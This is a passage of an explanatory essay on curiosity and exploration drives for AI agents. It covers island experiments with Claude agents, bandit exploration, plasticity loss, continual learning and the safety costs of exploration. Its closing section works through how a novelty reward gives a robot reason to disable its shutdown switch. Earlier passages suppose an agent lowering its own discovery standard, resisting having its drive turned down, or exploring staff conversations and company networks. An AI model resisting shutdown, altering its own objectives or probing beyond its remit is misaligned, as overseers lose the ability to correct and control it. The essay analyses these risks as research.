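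Notes also preserve mistakes. Agent 7 wrote that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. This was false, and the agent built significantly taller towers after the researchers deleted the note. Agent 12 recorded as "verified" that jumping lifted it by only about two centimetres, and advised itself not to waste time on climbing. The other 12 agents all learned to jump onto platforms, but Agent 12 never got onto one, either in its 30 hours or in the tests. It could have tried again, but it read its own advice at the start of each session. Cloos and colleagues suggest that agents could correct one another's errors by sharing their notes.

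The tests also don't show whether the agents were still learning at the end. They compare agents with 30 hours of experience to agents with none, so the result would be the same if all the useful learning had happened in the first ten hours. The memory files grew at a fairly steady rate throughout, but a file can grow without the agent learning anything useful, such as when it describes another sailboat. Testing copies of the same agents at hours 10, 20 and 30 would have shown whether their abilities had levelled off.

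### The message to continue

Opus 4.7 needed automated replies to stay active for 30 hours. Cloos and colleagues report that it frequently declared itself finished and waited for a reply. A program then answered, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." The agents' prompt already included a warning about these messages and an instruction not to waste time in an endless exchange with the program.

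Even with things to do and an explicit request to keep going, the agent became less active when the researchers let a session run for several hours, and it often fell into what they call idling loops. They introduced the hourly restarts for this reason. They mention the decline only as a technical matter, but it is probably their most direct evidence on the dark-room problem, because a highly capable agent tended to stop doing things unless it was restarted.

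The researchers don't explain the idling, but it may resemble the counting agent in the first section, which comes to expect darkness after enough time in the dark. A language model predicts text from what is already in its context. People rarely write page after page about doing nothing, so a reply consisting of one dot is improbable at first. After fifty such replies, another dot may be the most probable continuation. Emptying the context would then make a dot improbable again. Another possible explanation is that models work less well when their context is long or when a program has summarised it several times. Filling the context with hours of varied activity, without pauses, would help to tell these explanations apart.

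The loop can also lead to real discoveries. In the tower test, one newcomer built two towers, declared that this was the maximum possible with twelve blocks and reported that it had met the goal. It kept looking around, presumably because the program told it to continue. For fun, it fetched the rock from a platform, noticed that an extra block had appeared and threw the rock to see if that would produce more. It eventually completed at least five towers, but would have scored only two if the session had ended when it first considered itself finished.

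The same kind of pressure has a less productive result when two copies of a model talk to each other. Anthropic's Claude 4 system card (May 2025) describes conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 that were given prompts such as "You have complete freedom." In 90–100% of these conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They usually went on to thank each other and make poetic or spiritual remarks. By the thirtieth turn, many were exchanging emojis, Sanskrit words or blank messages. Across 200 such conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, Kyle Fish, who ran the experiments at Anthropic, recalls being struck that basically every conversation followed the same course.

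This is repetition, and the blank messages come close to idling. But when the researchers let the copies end the conversation, the copies did so after about seven turns, usually before the emojis and silences began. Most of the strange behaviour therefore came from turns that the models wouldn't have taken if they had been able to stop. Models may produce both the blank messages and the dots on the island when they have nothing more to write but the loop still requires a reply. However, telling a model it may leave also changes the prompt, and might itself suggest a short conversation.

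The loop guarantees that the model will produce something, but not that it will do anything new. The seven-turn conversations suggest that letting an agent end its own session doesn't bring it any closer to having a drive to continue.

### Removing the written curiosity

The island agents had a file that described them as naturally curious and easily bored, with a love of exploring and learning new things. This is about as explicit as a built-in drive can be, although it consists of words rather than a reward. Cloos and colleagues tested the file's influence by running five more Opus 4.7 agents without it and with a much shorter prompt, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities.

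If the result holds, the description of a curious character added little to what the model would have done anyway. But there are several reasons not to rely heavily on this result.

The sample was small. If removing the file halved an agent's chance of taking up bowling from 60% to 30%, at least two agents in a group of five without the file would still take it up 47% of the time. A comparison between groups of five and 13 agents could easily miss a difference of this size in any one activity, though it would probably detect a general collapse into idleness.

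The measure was also coarse. For each activity on a fixed list, another copy of Opus 4.7 checked whether the agent's notes ever mentioned it, so an agent that bowled once in 30 hours counted the same as one that bowled every hour. The researchers also made timelines of each agent's activities, but these leave out anything shorter than five minutes and so show short breaks as part of the activities around them. The file might therefore affect how long agents stay with an activity, or how often they pause, without affecting which activities they try.

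The researchers removed only some of the encouragement. The agents still had the memory template, which encouraged them to form hypotheses by suggesting that they write down techniques, mark beliefs as verified or uncertain, and note what would confirm or refute a hypothesis. The restarts and other settings also stayed the same, so the agents presumably still received the message "Please don't stop". The experiment therefore shows that Opus 4.7 doesn't need to be told that it is curious if it has a loop, a notebook meant for discoveries and an island full of movable objects. Further runs without the template, and others with a neutral message in place of that one, would show how much each contributes.

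### Differences between models

The same study also gave the description of a curious character to agents running on other models, five on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five on Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Both groups did much less than the Claude agents. Only one GPT-5.5 agent reported building a tower, no Kimi agent reported laying out a pattern on the ground, and only one of the ten reported reaching the Spire. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or tidying their files than the Claude agents did.

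These agents had been told that they were curious and easily bored, and the loop kept calling them too, but they still showed less variety than the Claude agents. This suggests that the models' training made the difference, but each model also ran inside its own company's coding program, with its own standard instructions. A program that tells the model to be brief and to stop when the work is finished could account for some of the difference in variety.

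The comparison between Claude models is cleaner because they all used the same program. Cloos and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 read the records of three Claude models' first ten hours, without seeing the models' names, and score how playful each episode was. Opus 4.7's total was about five times that of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and Sonnet 4.5's was in between. The totals add up the scores of every episode, so they reflect how much an agent did as well as how playfully it did it. Within this family, at least, the more capable models were more active.

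It is harder to determine which part of training is responsible. Szeider thinks his agents' behaviour probably reflects the text they learned from, which would include many accounts of people starting projects or wondering about consciousness. But GPT-5 always chose projects and Opus 4.1 always chose philosophy, even though companies train their models on broadly similar text. Later training probably explains much of that difference. Rewarding a model for completing tasks could easily lead it to invent a task when it has none.

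Self-conversations also vary by model. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a page in an independent wiki about Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists the most common topic in 200 conversations for each model. It was consciousness for Sonnet 4 (about 72%) and Opus 4 (about 35%), performativity for Opus 4.6 (about 46%), and the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5 (about 50%). The Opus 4 figure is lower than the 90–100% in the earlier system card, presumably because a conversation can touch on consciousness without it being the main topic. *Section 7*, another page in the wiki, reports that Mythos Preview most often talked about uncertainty (50%), and that 55% of its conversations ended in coherent loops of talk about the conversation rather than in emojis or bliss.

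Newer models thus favour different subjects, but their conversations still tend to become repetitive by the end. Two copies of a model can hardly avoid this, because they have the same training and no access to anything outside the conversation. Neither can tell the other much that it couldn't have written itself. The island agents, in contrast, had a physical environment, with rocks and gravity, that could prove them wrong.

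Anthropic also tested whether Claude Opus 4 would rather do nothing. The researchers repeatedly offered it two tasks and told it to complete whichever it preferred. The options included doing nothing, ending the interaction, and doing anything it liked. About 90% of the non-harmful tasks ranked above doing nothing, and the model tended to prefer free choice to specific instructions. This counts against the idea that the model is inclined to idle, but the result isn't surprising, because Anthropic had trained it to be helpful and the researchers had just asked it to pick a task.

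### Early commitment in bandit problems

The agents on the island were good at thinking of things to do, but agent 12 never returned to anything it had dismissed. Language models often show the same weakness in bandit problems, where they choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs.

In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent had to choose 50 times which of two other agents to hand a job to, one of which was better. The researchers ran the task 30 times with each model. The models usually settled on one agent within the first few rounds and kept choosing it to the end. In many runs, they settled on the worse one.

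An agent can settle permanently on the worse of two options after trying each once. Suppose the better option succeeds 70% of the time and the worse one 50%, and after the first two trials the agent always picks the one with the higher average. There is a 15% chance that the better option fails on its first trial while the worse one succeeds. The agent will then never return to the better option, because that option's average stays at 0 while the worse one's average, with at least one success, is always above 0. There is also a 35% chance that the agent locks onto the better option in the same way. Its record would look much the same in both cases because its choices would be equally consistent.

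A standard method called UCB, which the 2026 paper used for comparison, avoids this by favouring options the agent has seldom tried. A common version scores each option as

$$\text{average so far} + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n}}$$

where *t* is the number of choices made so far and *n* is how often the agent has picked that option. If the better option failed once and the agent then picked the worse one eight times, with an average of 0.5, their scores would be 2.10 and 1.24. The agent would go back to the better option, and in practice it would have done so sooner. In the experiment, UCB mostly chose the better agent while still checking the other now and then.

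Some models do much worse than others. *TextBandit* (2025) tested four small models that had to answer without reasoning first. Qwen3-4B chose the best option 89% of the time, compared with 37% for the larger Qwen3-8B, 32% for Llama-3.1-8B and 25% for Phi-2. The weaker models tended to stick with an option they had first picked at random. Larger models evidently don't always explore better, though stopping models from reasoning may hurt some more than others, and Qwen3-8B kept trying to reason anyway.

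The prompt seems to matter more in bandit problems than it did on the island. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) reports that models often committed early to a poor option when the prompt only implied that they should explore, and concludes that they don't recognize the need to explore without direct instruction. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) notes that some prompts helped GPT-4, while most models kept choosing whatever had been rewarded so far. The island and bandit results don't necessarily conflict. On an island, trying something new is an obvious way to pass the time, whereas in a bandit problem the agent has to choose an option that has recently done badly, for statistical reasons.

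Developers can also train models on such problems, as Rentschler and Roberts did. *When Greedy Wins* examined models trained by imitating UCB or by reinforcement learning. Both kinds of training improved the models' scores, mainly by making them better at exploiting what they had already found. Reinforcement learning can also make a model's answers more alike, as the previous section described, but nobody has shown that this entropy collapse causes models to settle on an option early. A trained model may therefore do well on average over a few dozen choices and still overlook an option that had one bad result at the start.

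## What a built-in drive to keep learning would have to specify

A designer who wants an agent to keep learning has to give it both a motive and the capacity to learn, because an agent can have either one without the other. Recent research on neural networks suggests that designers shouldn't take the capacity for granted.

### Networks that lose the ability to learn

A network's plasticity is how much new experience can still change it. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, tested how long plasticity lasts by giving image-recognition networks thousands of small tasks in a row. They made the tasks by pairing up 1,000 kinds of object from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. One task might be to tell cats from houses, and the next to tell stop signs from school buses. The tasks don't get harder, so a falling score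 means the network is getting worse at learning.

The networks classified up to 88% of the test pictures correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task they did little or no better than a linear network, the simplest kind. They did badly on the task they had just practised, unlike in catastrophic forgetting, where a network does badly on old tasks after learning new ones.

An experiment with a simulated ant shows the difference between motive and capacity even more clearly. The ant learned with the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO and earned a reward for moving forwards quickly and efficiently. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed in every episode. Neither the floor nor the reward had changed, so the ant had as much incentive to walk as ever. But most units in its network had become dormant, meaning they hardly responded to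 anything.

Dohare and colleagues think the trouble is a loss of variety. A network starts with random weights, which give its units many different responses, and ordinary training gradually uses this variety up. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps adding a little more. It tracks how useful each unit is with a running average:

$$u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01\,|h| \sum_k |w_k|$$

Here *h* is the unit's output and the *w*'s are the weights that carry it to the next layer. A unit gets a low score if its output or its outgoing weights are close to zero. Every so often, the algorithm picks the unit with the lowest score, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero so that the new unit doesn't disturb what the network already does. The new unit therefore starts with a score of zero, so the algorithm protects it from replacement until it has had time to become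 useful. In one experiment, the algorithm replaced about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates.

Networks trained this way kept their plasticity over 5,000 picture tasks. The ant kept improving for all 50 million steps when the researchers combined the method with a slight penalty on large weights. The penalty alone also helped in many tests, but it left the ant's weights too small for it to commit to a good way of walking. Several popular training techniques, including the Adam optimiser and dropout, made the loss of plasticity worse.

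These were small networks by current standards. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same effect in language models with 5 to 314 million parameters. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens per language, and went through the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which wasn't among the eight, measured how quickly it improved and threw the copy away. For most models, the earlier training at first made Vietnamese easier to learn. Eventually, though, every model began to learn it more slowly. The researchers fitted a curve to the point where this began:

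$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \times P^{0.8269}$$

*T* is the number of 5-billion-token blocks of training and *P* is the number of parameters, excluding those that store the vocabulary. Doubling a model's size multiplies the delay before it starts to lose plasticity by only about 1.77. The curve predicts that a model with a billion parameters would start to lose plasticity after about 1.8 trillion tokens, and one with 7 billion after about 9 trillion.

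Those predictions go well beyond the largest model tested, but they agree with an earlier finding that billion-parameter models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens. The effects were much smaller than the ant's collapse. They also appeared in three small models trained on all eight languages at once, so sudden changes of task can't be the whole cause, and the full cause is still unknown. The share of dormant units rose in some models but not in the 12-million-parameter one after the fifth cycle, although that model lost plasticity badly. All the models already had the usual penalty on large weights, which evidently wasn't enough. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues suggest stronger penalties and methods such as continual backpropagation, but they didn't test whether these work in language models.

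Loss of plasticity would also make a drive to learn unreliable, because learning progress depends both on how much there is left to learn and on how well the network can still learn it. In the earlier example of the lever, each pull halved the distance between the agent's prediction and the outcome, so the first pull lowered the error by 0.1875. If the network had lost plasticity and each pull closed only 1% of the distance, the first pull would lower the error by about 0.005. An agent rewarded for learning progress would then leave the lever as though it already understood it. An agent rewarded for prediction error would instead stay with almost anything new, which would remain as unpredictable to it as a noisy television. A designer therefore needs a separate check on the agent's capacity to learn, such as training a copy of it on something unfamiliar and seeing how fast it improves.

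### Frozen weights and written notes

Most deployed language models have frozen weights, as the first section explained, and an intrinsic reward changes a model only through training updates. Once the updates stop, the reward has no further effect, and the model keeps only the habits it has already acquired from that reward. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) write in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that deployed models learn "essentially *nothing*".

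That claim is a little too strong if the model can write notes. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares such a model to the main character of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body instead. Notes can hold facts, warnings and techniques, as the island agents' memory files did. They work best for things the model can put into words and already knows how to use.

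A robot that inspects pumps could write down that pump 3 vibrates more on cold mornings, and the note would be as good as a memory. Learning to hear when a bearing is about to fail is different, because even an experienced engineer may be unable to describe the sound. The robot could save recordings and compare new sounds with them, but its ability to hear the difference would still depend on its weights. Even ten years of notes, at 200 words a day, would come to roughly a million tokens, and some models can already take in that much text at once. But the model would also have to find the relevant note and act on it.

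Some methods fall between notes and full retraining. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, adds a small set of trainable weights to a frozen model. *Transformer* compares this to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which is fine for changing recipes but a poor way to turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. Google's Titans design runs a small memory module beside a frozen main model and updates the module's weights whenever something surprising happens. The system can then retain surprising information, but nothing in this design gives it a reason to seek that information out.

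Developers can also keep training a deployed model. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, describe Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Its developers collect data on which suggestions people accept, update the model and release it again, in cycles of 1.5 to 2 hours. The developers reported 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate. The ride-hailing company Lyft's matching system also learns from completed rides.

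Neither system needs a curiosity drive, because millions of users supply fresh feedback whatever the system does. Behdin and colleagues limit their case for continual learning to deployments with reliable feedback of this kind. An inspection robot on a quiet site gets little such feedback. If there are no leaks for a year, the robot can't determine from its record of successes whether it would detect one.

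### An agent that never stops learning

Defining what it means for an agent to keep learning is harder than it looks. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, call a problem continual if none of the agents that perform best on it ever stops learning. To make this exact, they start with a set of fixed ways of behaving, which they call a basis. For a neural network, each possible setting of the weights could be one member of the basis, and training moves the agent from one member to another. An agent has stopped learning if, from some point on, it behaves exactly like a single member of the basis. A continual learner never settles in this way.

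Abel and colleagues give the example of an agent whose world switches between ten versions, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a switch at each step. The agent can't observe which version it is in, and each version calls for different behaviour. An agent that kept updating its estimates at a constant rate earned more reward than one whose updates shrank towards zero. They call this result unsurprising, but it shows why it can be a mistake for an agent to stop learning.

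The definition leaves open what the agent should learn, or even whether it learns anything useful. Suppose the basis has two members, "always leave the light on" and "always leave it off". The agent from the first section that flicks a light switch on and off for ever never settles on either, so it counts as a continual learner. If someone adds "flick the switch at every step" to the basis, the same agent no longer counts. Abel and colleagues prove that, apart from one special case, every continual problem stops being continual under some other basis. They reply that limits on memory and computing power narrow the choice in practice. That is reasonable for a network of known size, but an agent can still change its behaviour endlessly without gaining knowledge.

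Behdin and colleagues also leave plasticity loss and forgetting to future work. Their definition depends on which agents perform best, so it gives no reason to keep learning when a fixed strategy is already optimal. Their example is a checkers program that has provably solved the game. They argue that few real deployments are like this, since even a factory arm that repeats one movement will drift as its joints wear.

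### An inspection robot on a predictable site

Suppose the inspection robot patrols a pumping station every night, reading 40 gauges and looking for leaks. After six months it can predict almost every reading. Its owner knows the pumps will wear and staff will alter the pipes, so she wants the robot to keep learning and asks for a curiosity drive. The designer must still decide at least five things.

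One thing the drive would have to specify is the quantity it seeks. If the robot gets a reward for prediction error, it could keep watching steam escape from a vent because the steam's movement stays unpredictable. A reward for empowerment could keep it waiting by the lifts, where it has the most options. A reward for learning progress would get it away from the steam, but on a site it already understands, that reward would fall to almost nothing and the robot would go back to its usual round. That would be fine on most nights, but it might miss a change in a pump that it had no reason to look at.

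*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines an open-ended system as one whose output is both novel and learnable to an observer. The steam is new every second but there is little to learn from it, and the gauges are easy to learn but no longer new, so neither meets both conditions. The choice of observer makes a big difference. If the robot is the observer, it could spend months discovering things that the station's engineers have known for years. If the engineers are the observers, the robot would have to find something new to them, which is closer to what the owner is paying for.

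Hughes and colleagues also claim that any superhuman AI must be open-ended. This is plausible if "superhuman" includes making discoveries that people haven't made. But a system could make such discoveries because people or a separate program keep giving it new problems, so the claim doesn't show that the agent itself needs a drive. It also has little bearing on a robot whose job is to read gauges.

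The designer must then decide what the robot should learn about. A drive with no limits on its subject would reward the robot for learning when the guards take their breaks, what the staff say to each other and what is on the company's network. But if the designer limits the drive to the 40 gauges, the robot may never examine a new pipe behind them. The designer must also limit how the robot learns, because turning a valve to find out what it does might flood the basement. "Any equipment on the site, by looking and listening only" would be a sensible start.

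Curiosity also competes with the assigned task for the robot's time. Suppose reading a gauge takes a minute and earns 1 point. A storeroom the robot has never entered offers 4 bits of information in the first minute, 2 in the second, 1 in the third and so on. The weight η is the number of points each bit earns.

| Points per bit (η) | Points for the first three minutes in the storeroom | What the robot does |
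|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 | Never enters while there are gauges left to read |
| 1 | 4, 2, 1 | Leaves after two or three minutes |
| 10 | 40, 20, 10 | Leaves after six minutes |

If the weight is too low, the drive has almost no effect, and if it is too high, the robot leaves several gauges unread on a short night. The right value depends on how much harm a missed gauge could do, which the robot can't work out from its information gain. A time budget may be safer than a weight. The owner could allow ten minutes of exploration after each complete round, which limits the time spent exploring however large the curiosity reward is. But the robot would have to stop after ten minutes even if it had found something important.

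### When curiosity should end and return

The designer also needs to decide when the drive is satisfied. Ady and colleagues point out that someone who has enjoyed a novel usually goes back to the bookshop rather than straight back to the first page. Many curiosity rewards instead encourage the agent to return to the place where it found something out, because they reward it for reaching that place.

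Ady, Günther and colleagues (2022), in *Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning*, built a simple agent that treats the question and the answer differently. It moves around a grid of 11 by 11 squares. When it visits the central square, the program picks a random target near the top and gives the agent a temporary set of values that leads it straight there. The program deletes these values when the agent arrives. The agent also has a persistent set of values, *V*, which stores its long-term preferences. After each move, the algorithm adjusts the value of the square that the agent has just left in proportion to

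$$\delta = R + \gamma V(x') - \big[V(x) + V_{\text{curious}}(x)\big]$$

Here *x* is that square, *x*′ is the next one and *R* is the reward, which is always zero in this experiment. The temporary value *V*<sub>curious</sub> is zero at the target and negative elsewhere. If it is −5 at the central square and the agent has no long-term preferences yet, δ is +5, so the central square becomes more attractive. The target gains no value this way. After 5,000 steps, the agent had learned to head for the place where questions arose, while the places where they were answered had gained little value.

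This is a neat way to let curiosity end without the agent losing it altogether. But the researchers specified by hand what makes the agent curious and what satisfies it, and they say that a complete agent would have to recognise gaps in its knowledge for itself. The central square also raises a new question on every visit, and the answers are random locations of no further use. The agent can therefore satisfy its curiosity each time and still go round the same loop indefinitely without learning anything that lasts.

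Without a rule for when its curiosity is satisfied, the inspection robot might investigate the same rattling pump every night, long after an engineer had explained the noise. If its curiosity were satisfied permanently, it would never listen to that pump again, even after someone had replaced the bearing. One solution is to let curiosity return as the robot's knowledge goes out of date. Suppose each pump has a 1% chance of changing on any given day. The table shows how much the robot can expect to learn about whether a pump has changed since the last inspection.

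| Days since the last inspection | Chance that the pump has changed | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.08 bits |
| 7 | 6.8% | 0.36 bits |
| 30 | 26.0% | 0.83 bits |

If the robot inspects a pump whenever it expects to learn at least 0.3 bits, it will return every six days. That interval depends on how fast the robot assumes the pump changes, and if it assumed no change, it would never go back.

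### Who may change the drive

These settings can't stay the same forever. If builders spend a month at the station, almost everything there becomes informative, and the robot may neglect its gauges until someone turns the drive down. If the robot can change the settings itself, it may lower the standard for a discovery because that is easier than discovering something. If every technician can change them, someone may raise the weight on a quiet night and forget to lower it. The owner could reserve changes for herself and log them, but the robot might have a reason to resist having its drive turned down if it expects a strong drive to bring more discoveries.

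How easily anyone can change the drive also depends on where the designer puts it.

| Place | How fixed it is | How easy it is to inspect | How to revise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward during training | Its effects stay in the weights, but later training can weaken them | The formula is readable, but its effects on the model are hard to trace | Train the model again |
| Architecture, as a separate module | Permanent unless someone replaces the module | The module may be readable even if its inputs are not | Replace the module and test everything that depends on it |
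| Prompt | Weak, since other text can outweigh it | Anyone can read the words, but their effect is uncertain | Edit the text |
| Surrounding program | Permanent unless someone edits the code | The code is readable and easy to test | Edit the code |

For the inspection robot, most of these choices probably belong in the surrounding program. A few lines of code could enforce the time budget, schedule the return visits and keep the robot away from the valves, and the owner could check that they work. The program can send the robot to pump 3, but the model needs suitable training to be good at noticing what is odd there. A sentence in the prompt about being curious would be easiest to add, but removing a whole file of such sentences made no clear difference to what the island agents did.

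### A hard-wired cost

In a position paper, Yann LeCun, then at Meta, proposed building drives into an agent's architecture, so that its behaviour comes from intrinsic objectives rather than hard-wired programs or external rewards (LeCun, 2022). The agent uses a model of the world to predict the results of possible actions, and a cost module scores those results by the discomfort they involve. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, part of this module, the intrinsic cost, is "hard-wired and immutable". A second part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost. The agent chooses actions that keep the intrinsic cost low over the long run.

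LeCun rejects hard-wired programs, but he can consistently hard-wire the cost function because the designer fixes what counts as discomfort and the agent works out what to do about it. Since the cost function is immutable, neither the agent nor anyone who merely trains it further can change the drive.

But a fixed cost only prevents stagnation if it includes something that stagnation makes worse. Meta AI's examples are damage to the agent, breaking behavioural rules and wasting energy. An agent with only these costs would do best to switch off its motors and stay where it was, much like the agent in the dark room. The designer would have to add a cost for unanswered questions or lost chances to learn, and would then face all the same choices as in the pumping station example.

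The cost may also be less fixed than it looks. In slides LeCun presented in April 2022, the planner applies the cost to states that the world model predicts. If the agent keeps learning, its internal description of the world may change while the cost formula stays the same, so a formula that once responded to unfamiliar machinery could end up responding to something else. To rule this out, a designer would have to keep part of the agent's perception fixed as well, which would limit what it could learn.

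### A controller that decides when to learn

Dupoux and colleagues give more attention to when an agent should learn, and from what. In their design, System A builds a model of the world by observing, System B learns how to reach goals by acting, and System M controls both. System M monitors signals such as prediction errors, uncertainty and energy levels, and uses them to switch the other two systems between learning, planning and acting. It can also replay stored experiences to them, as animals' brains appear to do during sleep.

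In the pumping station, System M might detect that the gauge readings had become predictable and turn off learning while the robot read them. If pump 3 started to behave strangely, System M could send the robot for a closer look, save the recordings and train System A on them while the robot was charging. The weights of Systems A and B would then keep changing after deployment, which would supply much of what a frozen model lacks. The design would also need networks that stay plastic for years, because a controller can't restore plasticity just by switching learning on.

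System M doesn't learn during the agent's life. Dupoux and colleagues propose setting it through a process modelled on evolution. A designer builds all three systems from a set of parameters that acts as a genome. The agent then lives a whole simulated life, in which A and B learn under M's control. At the end, a fitness function scores that life, and an outer algorithm adjusts the parameters before the next one. Each life provides only one data point, so Dupoux and colleagues expect to need millions of lives. If one simulated year at the pumping station took an hour to compute, a million such years would take about 114 years on a single machine, although a designer could run many at once.

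The designer would then write the fitness function and choose the simulated worlds instead of writing the drive by hand. These choices would largely determine the drive. If the simulated stations never changed, the process would favour controllers that stopped learning once they knew the route, since further learning would take time and bring no benefit. Dupoux and colleagues recommend making the simulated worlds gradually more varied and unpredictable. That should favour controllers that keep learning, at least if the real station changes in similar ways.

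A controller produced like this would be fixed but might be hard to understand, because nobody would have written its rules. Dupoux and colleagues say people may need ways to audit System M and intervene in it. They also warn that an agent guided by internal signals such as curiosity could pursue those signals in harmful ways, as animals do in addiction. They offer the design only as a blueprint and think fully autonomous learning systems of broad scope are probably decades away.

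## Safety costs of a fixed drive to explore

A fixed drive to explore rewards an agent for trying unfamiliar things, whether or not anyone needs it to. Such an agent may do something it can't undo, resist shutdown, put exploring ahead of what people want, or behave in ways nobody foresaw. Each problem has at least a partial remedy, but many remedies weaken the drive, so a designer who uses them has to accept some stagnation.

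### Harm that the agent can't undo

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes ergodicity, which means that an agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from every mistake. A video game that restarts after every loss comes close to meeting this assumption, but a robot that floods a pumping station can't start again.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, drop this assumption and ask what happens to an agent that explores thoroughly. They study agents that are "asymptotically optimal", which means that in any world a computer could simulate, they eventually do as well as possible from wherever they are:

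$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\big[V^*(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}(h_{<t})\big] = 0$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is everything that has happened before step *t*. $V^{\pi}$ is the future reward the agent can expect on average from its own way of acting, with later rewards counting for less, and $V^*$ is the most it could expect from any way of acting from the same point. This standard is modest because an agent that has fallen into a trap can meet it by earning as much reward as is still possible there.

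Even so, Cohen and colleagues prove that with probability 1, every possible event either happens to such an agent or becomes permanently inaccessible to it. One such event is the agent's own destruction. They call an agent that can no longer destroy itself incapacitated, because a capable agent in the real world can normally find a way to do so.

The theorem also assumes that the real world offers no way to earn nearly the maximum reward forever. Suppose a robot has turned a valve twice without any benefit. In some possible world, everything so far would have looked the same, but a third turn would bring the maximum reward from then on. A robot that never touched the valve again would do badly in that world, so a robot that is sure to do well in every world has to turn it a third time. The same argument applies to a fourth turn, and so on. The robot must therefore try every plan infinitely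 often in any situation that keeps recurring. If one of those plans has a 1% chance of destroying the robot each time, the robot has about a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 attempts.

Exploring less and less often doesn't necessarily solve this. Suppose turning a certain valve permanently floods the station. The table shows how likely the robot is to have turned it under three exploration schedules.

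| Chance of turning the valve on night *n* | After 100 nights | After 1,000 nights | After 10,000 nights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every night | 63.4% | 99.996% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in (*n* + 99), so 1% at first and then less | 50.3% | 91.0% | 99.0% |
| 1% divided by *n*² | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

On the second schedule, the nightly chance shrinks towards zero, but disaster is still certain over enough nights. Cohen and colleagues describe three well-known asymptotically optimal agents that explore less as they learn but still try everything.

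The theorem doesn't cover every curious agent, because an ordinary curiosity reward doesn't guarantee success in every possible world. Its second outcome is also harmless for many machines. If the owner locks the valve, a robot that only reads gauges can no longer cause a flood, but it loses nothing useful. Cohen and colleagues likewise wouldn't call a chess program incapacitated just because it can't destroy itself. The theorem is most worrying for an agent that people expect to handle any situation.

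A simple curiosity reward poses a more immediate danger, because one turn of the valve is enough to cause harm. The robot may also expect to learn the most from valves it has never turned, and the reward doesn't distinguish valves that are merely unfamiliar from those that staff avoid for good reason.

An agent can avoid such traps by accepting that it may miss something. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he never tried it to find out.

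AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises its expected reward across all computable worlds, can make the same choice. In a simplified example, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while a button gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 after that. The agent initially assigns a 50% chance to the button never giving a reward. Pressing it once at the start raises the agent's expected average reward from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent presses it at step 100 and gets nothing, another press is worth at most about 0.455, so the agent never presses it again. Cohen and colleagues think that stopping can be reasonable. Stagnating lets the agent avoid wasted or dangerous trials, but there is still about a 1% chance that the button would eventually have given a reward, and the agent will never find out.

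### Learning from a mentor

Cohen and colleagues also designed an agent, Mentee, that never explores on its own. When it expects to learn a lot, it is more likely to hand control to a mentor, who could be a person, and it learns from what follows. Otherwise it takes the action it expects to earn the most reward. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the chance that it hands over control falls towards zero.

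The test of Mentee used a 10 by 10 grid where each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap. A dispenser gave 0.75 points per step on average, but an agent that entered a trap lost 30 points at every step from then on, so one step in a trap cancelled 40 steps at the dispenser. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher on average than its mentor and the three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on only about 6.7% of steps.

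This was a favourable test because the mentor knew every danger, which an engineer in a real pumping station might not. Mentee can also still make a fatal mistake when it acts on its own, since the protection covers only its exploration. If a mentor could recognise every dangerous action in advance, Cohen and colleagues would rather let the mentor veto those actions. They prefer Mentee where a mentor might not realise that a complicated sequence is dangerous but avoid it anyway because it is unfamiliar.

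Mentee is a sensible model for an agent that has to learn a dangerous job. It is less useful against stagnation, because it learns only from what the mentor is willing to try and asks for help less and less often.

### Reluctance to stop

A drive to explore can also give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown. Suppose a robot has finished its task but still earns 0.2 points of novelty reward per step. With 100 steps left, continuing is worth 100 × 0.2 = 20 points, while shutdown is worth 0 because the robot earns nothing once it is off. Without the novelty reward, both would be worth 0, and the robot would have no reason to prefer either.

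If disabling the switch takes five steps, the robot gives up 1 point and can still earn 19. Disabling it therefore raises the robot's expected score whenever the robot estimates more than a 5% chance that someone is about to use the switch.

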